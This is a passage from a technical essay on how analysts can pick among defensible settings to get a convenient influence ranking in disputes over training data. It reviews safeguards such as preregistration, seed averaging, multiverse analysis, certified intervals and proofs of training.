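If a company picks a ranking that clears it, the writer suing it can look for a defensible ranking that doesn't. Searching on both sides mostly makes both rankings worthless as evidence, rather than cancelling the company's advantage. Suppose that a setting fixed in advance puts a book in the top group 84% of the time if the book was influential and 16% of the time if it wasn't. Finding the book there is then useful evidence, because it is about five times as likely if the book was influential. If the writer instead reports the most favorable of 20 independent rankings, the book appears in the top group almost 100% of the time if it was influential and 97% of the time if it wasn't, so finding it there is almost no evidence of influence. The company's ranking is equally uninformative for the same reason.

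If the court disregards both rankings as worthless, the side without the burden of proof benefits. A writer who has to prove that a model relied on a book would then lose.

The two sides also rarely have the same means to search. Computing influence scores requires the model's parameters and training data, which the company has. The writer may have to use a smaller stand-in model, and the company can then object that it is a different model. An opponent's search is more useful when it fails, because if a well-funded opponent with full access can't find a defensible setting that changes the book's rank, the rank probably doesn't depend on the analyst's choices.

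### Tuning in good faith

An honest analyst can end up with the same ranking as a dishonest one. Suppose the analyst starts with λ = 0.001, sees what look like irrelevant outliers at the top, and changes λ to 0.01. The top examples now look sensible, so the analyst stops. This is normal practice in much of machine learning. But if the examples look sensible because they match what the analyst expected, the procedure favours sources the analyst already believed to be important or that a client had mentioned.

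Simmons and colleagues blame this kind of search on ambiguity combined with the wish for a particular result, not on malice. They looked through about 30 articles in one psychology journal to see which reaction times researchers had discarded as too fast. The cut-offs ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and some researchers used a percentage or a number of standard deviations instead. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can sincerely believe that the rule with the best result was also the right one. Published values of λ vary at least as much as these cut-offs.

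*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of research on equally good models, sorts developers' choices by the reason behind them. A choice is intentional if the developer understands its effect, conventional if it follows custom or convenience, and arbitrary if nobody can predict its effect before training. Most real choices mix these. Dropping near-duplicates from a test set is largely intentional, copying λ from an earlier paper is conventional, and the seed is arbitrary. An analyst who has seen the rankings knows what each choice does to the client's example, so even the seed can become an intentional choice, and the published report would look the same as if it had been picked arbitrarily.

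A convenient ranking doesn't prove fraud, because the analyst may have tuned the settings honestly. But honest intent doesn't make the ranking more reliable, and someone who loses a payment because the analyst stopped tuning too soon loses as much as if the analyst had cheated them deliberately.

Tuning is much less of a problem when the analyst can't see the ranking. For example, the rule from Wang and colleagues sets λ without using the rank of any training example. Noise still affects the result, but the analyst hasn't chosen λ to favour a particular owner. Tuning on a task such as finding mislabelled examples offers similar protection, provided the analyst looks only at performance on that task.

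### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how often somebody can get a convenient influence ranking by choosing among defensible settings. The evidence from psychology, feature explanations and data values makes it plausible, but influence rankings have many more entries than a list of input features, and the variation between settings may have a different structure. An experiment could test it directly:

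1. Choose a network for which retrained models are already public, such as the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 that Vary and colleagues used, so that the quality of each setting is cheap to check.
2. Ask several specialists to list the settings they would accept, before anyone computes a ranking or names a target.
3. Pick target examples at random from different parts of the ranking, along with groups of similar examples that stand for the holdings of one owner.
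4. Compute the ranking under every accepted setting, and record how often each target enters or leaves the top 100 as the number of tries grows.
5. Vary λ, the checkpoint, the test examples and the seed separately and then together, and record the computing time for each.
6. Run a purpose-built attack on the same targets and compare its success rate, computing time and loss of accuracy with those of the search.
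7. Give other specialists a mixture of settings picked for their result and settings picked at random, and ask them which are which.

The rankings from the fourth step would give the gap $d$ for every target and the correlation between settings, both of which have to be assumed in the toy model. They would also show whether an owner's examples rise and fall together. The experiment should score some test examples that the searcher never saw, because a ranking picked for one test set may not work as well on another, as happened to some extent with the attack by Yadav and colleagues.

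Selective reporting would rarely work, and a manipulator would still need an attack, if most targets had gaps of 3 or more or if 200 settings behaved like two or three independent tries. But if typical gaps were near 1 and changing λ and the test examples was enough to cross them, a manipulator could get the ranking they wanted in an afternoon on a single computer.

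## What makes selective reporting harder

To report selectively, an analyst must be free to choose a setting and able to see the rankings before choosing. Safeguards can remove either condition or reveal the rankings that the analyst left unpublished.

### Settings fixed in advance

An analyst can write down every setting before anyone computes a ranking, as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan before they collect data. The analyst may still guess which setting will favour a client, but can't check the guess before committing to it. Registration takes almost no computation. A company can keep its plan private for a while by publishing only a hash of it, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan.

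An analyst who registers the settings in advance can't tune them by looking at the results, and a poor value of λ fixed too early can make the scores much worse. Registering a rule for choosing λ instead of a number, such as the retraining-free rule from Wang and colleagues, partly avoids this problem, but the plan must also list the candidate values and the test examples to average over.

A fixed setting can still give the wrong answer. In the toy model of the search, an example one standard deviation short of the cut-off passes it 16% of the time under a single setting. Anyone who loses money in those cases does so by chance rather than through manipulation.

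A licence can specify the method and λ before a seller hands over any data, but in a lawsuit the company usually has the model already and could compute rankings privately before it registers a plan. It could also register several plans and later mention only one, so the register has to be public and show every plan.

Test examples need particular care because they are so easy to change. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for a related problem, in which an auditor checks a company's claims about a language model without seeing its weights. The auditor first fixes the measure, such as the average loss. The company then publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the company can't tailor the model to them.

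The same order would stop a company from training several models and keeping the one that ranks a disputed book lowest on a known test set. But it lets the auditor choose the test texts, and the auditor may also have a client with a stake in the result. Drawing the texts at random from an agreed pool would prevent either side from choosing them.

### Averages over runs

Averaging the scores from ten runs with different seeds divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so a gap of 1 standard deviation in the toy model becomes a gap of 3.2. A manipulator should then expect to need about 1,300 tries instead of about 6. Each try now takes ten training runs, so the search takes about 13,000 runs, while an honest analyst needs only ten.

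This calculation assumes that all the noise comes from the seed. If half the variance instead comes from λ, which is the same for every run in an average, then averaging ten runs widens the gap only to 1.35 standard deviations, and a search that varies both λ and the seeds takes about 11 tries. Averaging therefore protects far better against selecting the seed than against selecting λ.

Averaging also fails if the analyst can choose which runs to average. An analyst who trains 30 models and keeps the ten most favourable will close a gap of 1 more than half the time, with 30 runs instead of 13,000. The analyst must therefore fix the seeds before training, along with the rest of the recipe, because a trivial change to the batch size would produce ten new models from the same seeds.

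Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose computing the random seed from the training data. A program hashes each training example, combines the hashes with a number chosen by the developer, and hashes the result. Anyone with the example hashes and the number can confirm that the developer used the right seed. The scheme is meant to stop developers from forging a training record, not from trying several seeds. Developers get to choose the number so that they can run several experiments, and because it has 32 bits, they have about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Even without the number, adding a space to one document would give a new seed.

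A seed that nobody can predict works better for this purpose. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a system that rewards people for training models and derives each seed from the latest block of a public blockchain. A model prepared earlier with a different seed fails the check. For an influence ranking, the analyst could register the recipe first and name a future block that will supply all ten seeds. Naming the block in advance prevents the analyst from waiting for one whose seeds give a ranking they like.

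### Every defensible setting

The parties can ask to see the results of every setting instead of agreeing on one. In multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, researchers do this for ordinary data analysis. They list the defensible options at each decision, run every sensible combination and publish all the results. Specification-curve analysis plots these results as a curve from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath that marks the choices behind each point. Researchers then repeat the procedure on data with no real effect, for example by shuffling the group labels, to see how often chance alone produces such a curve.

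For an influence ranking, each point on the curve would be the disputed example's rank under one setting. Five seeds, four checkpoints and ten values of λ give 200 settings. Suppose the example is a book that ranks in the top 100 under all 120 settings with the six smallest values of λ and under none of the other 80. Its owner could truthfully report a setting where the book ranks in the top 100, and the company could truthfully report one where it doesn't. The full curve would show that the two results differ because of λ, and that the seed and checkpoint don't affect whether the book makes the top 100.

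There is no obvious way to shuffle the data that would remove only the book's influence. Analysts could instead draw the same curve for a thousand other books in the training set. The disputed book is unusual if only five of them reach the top 100 in as many settings as it does. This comparison would not show that the book caused anything, since all the settings could share an error.

Reporting a complete grid requires an honest analyst to run every setting that a dishonest one would try in secret. The grid makes omissions easy to spot because a missing combination leaves a gap. But whoever chooses the settings still has some control over the result. If the book's owner adds ten more small values of λ, the book reaches the top 100 in 320 of 400 settings instead of 120 of 200, raising its share from 60% to 80%. The company can instead add crude settings that make every ranking look unstable.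 The parties therefore need to agree on the settings first, and they could exclude poor ones by requiring a minimum LDS, which now takes less computation to estimate.

A curve doesn't rank the examples, so a buyer still needs a way to decide whom to pay. One solution is to pay for each example in proportion to the share of settings in which it makes the top 100. The total payment stays the same, and changing the result under one of 200 settings changes the payment for an example by only 0.5% of the full amount. A seller would then have to change the list of settings substantially to gain much.

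### Certified intervals

Another approach is to publish a range for each score that covers every value the score could take under a set of allowed changes. If the ranges of two training examples don't overlap, none of those changes can reverse their order. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) computes such ranges for TRAK. The allowed changes are to the training data, such as added noise or a few missing examples.

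The TRAK score is $\tau=\phi_{\text{test}}^\top Q^{-1}\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ and $\phi_{\text{test}}$ are the gradient features of the training and test examples, and $Q$ is the average of $\phi_j\phi_j^\top$ over the training set, plus damping. When the dataset is allowed to change, the range for the score is $\tau\pm\varepsilon L$. The size of the allowed change, $\varepsilon$, is measured by the average distance examples must move to turn one dataset into the other, and $L$ bounds how much the score can change per unit of distance.

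The score divides by the eigenvalues of $Q$, so a step in a direction with a tiny eigenvalue can change the score enormously, whereas ordinary distance weights every direction equally. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue was about 271,000 times the smallest. The resulting bound $L$ was about 77 million, all the ranges overlapped, and the method certified 0% of ranking pairs.

Li and colleagues therefore measure distance with the same matrix that appears in the score:

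$$d(z,z')=\sqrt{(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))^\top Q^{-1}(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))}.$$

If $Q$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, a step of 0.1 has length 0.1 in the steep direction but length 1 in the flat direction. So a given $\varepsilon$ allows much less movement in flat directions, where the score is most sensitive. With this distance, $L$ fell 76-fold to about 1 million, and the method certified 68.7% of ranking pairs.

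The new certificate covers a different set of changes to the data, but the TRAK scores are the same and no steadier than before. One unit of $\varepsilon$ means something different under each distance, so the 76-fold reduction isn't a like-for-like gain. The paper's text also gives no value of $\varepsilon$ for the 68.7%. The reduction varied widely, reaching 3,015-fold in a second experiment with only 5,000 training images.

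The new bound depends on a quantity called self-influence, $s(z)=\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$, which is large for unusual examples:

$$L=2\sqrt{s(z_{\text{test}})\,s(z_i)}\;\max_j\sqrt{s(z_j)}.$$

Outliers therefore get the widest ranges. This helps against a data provider who submits outliers to collect more payments, because a buyer could refuse to pay for places that the certificate doesn't support. When the team gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, 94.1% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth by self-influence. For test images unlike the training data, the algorithm caps $s(z_{\text{test}})$ to keep the bound from growing too large. The cap makes the ranges narrower than the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for those images.

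The team used a ResNet-18 but trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 parameters, on features learnt from another dataset. They also used a single λ of 0.0001. The certificate treats λ and the trained model as fixed, and changing either one changes both the scores at the centre of the ranges and the width of the ranges.

Example B clearly outranked example A at λ = 0.001, and A clearly outranked B at λ = 1, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ their ranges don't overlap at either setting. Two analysts using different values of λ could then publish valid certificates for opposite rankings. Heavier damping also shrinks the ranges faster than it shrinks the gaps between scores, which gives an analyst a defensible reason to choose a large λ.

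### Recomputation by an outside party

To expose selective reporting, an outsider has to try other settings, because repeating the published calculation can't reveal it. This requires the final weights, the training data and the code. To check the choice of seed or architecture, the outsider also has to train more models.

Choi and colleagues describe the access to the training process needed to verify which data a developer used. The developer hands over the data, their order, the code, the hyperparameters and a series of checkpoints. An influence check would need much the same material. The checker also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Repeating every run in full is impractical, because a government that did so would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers together.

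Their less compute-intensive test relies on a model briefly overfitting to the data it has just seen. If a checkpoint doesn't fit the data that supposedly came just before it unusually well, the record is probably false. With 1% of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training run, and the checker retrains only a few segments. However, the tests can't detect small undeclared additions, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't yet detect copyright violations. A company could therefore leave a disputed book out of the declared data, and the book would never appear in any ranking.

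Retraining may not exactly reproduce even an honest record. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that training on three types of graphics card gave different results with the same seed and software. A different ranking after retraining may come from the hardware rather than dishonesty. The paper proposes a way to control these differences. Checks that start from the saved weights largely avoid the problem.

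Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an early scheme for checking training, required developers to share their training data with the checker. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. This would narrow the gap between a company that can search through settings freely and a writer who can't. Anyone the writer hires to run the checks should still register their settings first, because they have the same reason to search as someone hired by the company.

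### Proofs of training

Yadav and colleagues suggested a cryptographic defence, the zero-knowledge proof of training, which lets others check training without seeing the data or the weights. The developer commits to the data and the model, then proves that a stated training procedure produces the model from the data. The procedure itself usually becomes public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, though many companies treat it as a trade secret.

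The proofs also take far longer than training. According to Liang and colleagues, a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, so 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* puts the figure at 22 minutes for a batch of 16 examples.) Recent systems reduce the time by proving less:

- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.
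- Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a signed record of every training step and replay a random 1% of them.
- Liang and colleagues don't prove the training at all. They prove only what loss the committed model has on the auditor's test texts.

| System | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per training step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model with small LoRA matrices (rank 8) | 16.8 seconds per training step |
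| The same | Language model with larger LoRA matrices (rank 16) | 31.2 seconds per training step |
| *Training Witnesses* | Language model with 2 billion parameters | At most 19% more training time and 11% more memory |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds per evaluation |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per evaluation |

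Proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning takes about two days at 16.8 seconds per step, and a laptop can verify the final proof in a fifth of a second. The figures for *zkLLMPoT* cover only the main operations of the network, so a complete proof would take longer.

Liu and Sharma's method is the only one in the table that certifies the pretraining of a language model with tolerable overhead. For each training step, it records fingerprints of the data and of the parameters before and after the update. If a developer cheats on 300 steps and each has a 1% chance of being replayed, the replays alone have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The fast version's security depends on an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter this program, which is a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof.

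All of these systems certify one model at a time. A company can train 20 models honestly, get a valid certificate for each and publish only the one with the most convenient ranking. Readers would learn nothing about the other 19 from that certificate. A proof of training also doesn't cover the influence calculation. A further proof could show that the company used λ = 0.01 as stated, but not that it chose 0.01 before seeing the results.

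A certificate becomes more useful if the developer can't choose the seed. The parties could proceed in this order:

1. The developer registers the data, the training recipe and the rule for λ.
2. A public source of randomness supplies the seeds.
3. The developer trains with those seeds and produces a certificate for each run.
4. A neutral party draws the test examples from an agreed pool.
5. The developer computes the ranking and publishes it.

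Secret runs with other seeds would then be useless, because no certificate for them would match the registered seeds. A developer who saw an unwelcome ranking could still claim that the run had crashed and ask for new seeds, so the register would also have to list abandoned runs. None of the papers on proofs discussed here proposes this procedure for influence rankings. The procedure also comes too late for models already trained.

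Proofs could also help outsiders try other settings. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. Auditors can then request the value of a function of their choice, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. In principle, that function could be an influence score with the auditor's own λ. The writer's side could then try settings that the company never published, without seeing the training data, though the inverse curvature matrix would probably make each proof require a lot of computation.

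### Explanations in a dispute

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, doubt that after-the-fact explanations should settle disputes at all. In their comparison, engineers debugging a model together all want the most informative explanation, while a bank that has to explain a refused loan wants one that the applicant can't contest.

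Bordt and colleagues' argument concerns explanations of single decisions, such as SHAP values. A complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. A bank explaining a loan decision can choose the method, its parameters, the model and the reference data, and often nobody can show that a choice was wrong. On a dataset of German loan applicants, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if ..." for every person. On a diabetes dataset, 94% of two models' predictions were the same, but the explanations for the same prediction could differ between the models. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods, but think too many plausible ones remain.

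They conclude that an examiner with enough access to check the explanations should ignore them and test the model directly. To find out whether a bank discriminates, for example, the examiner can submit applications and compare approval rates across groups.

This argument applies only partly to influence rankings. Retraining without an example has a definite average effect for a given training recipe, even if measuring it takes thousands of runs, so influence scores can be right or wrong. But the bank's freedom to choose closely resembles the influence analyst's.

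The advice to test the model directly is the hardest part to apply to language models. Querying a bank's model shows whom it rejects, but there is no similar query for how much a language model learnt from one book. The direct test is to retrain the model without the book, which almost nobody can afford to do for a large model.

Someone persuaded by Bordt and colleagues might prefer a payment rule that needs no ranking, such as STIM's equal division of its training fee. Nobody can manipulate an equal share by choosing λ, but a song that shaped thousands of generated tracks earns no more from that fee than one that shaped none.
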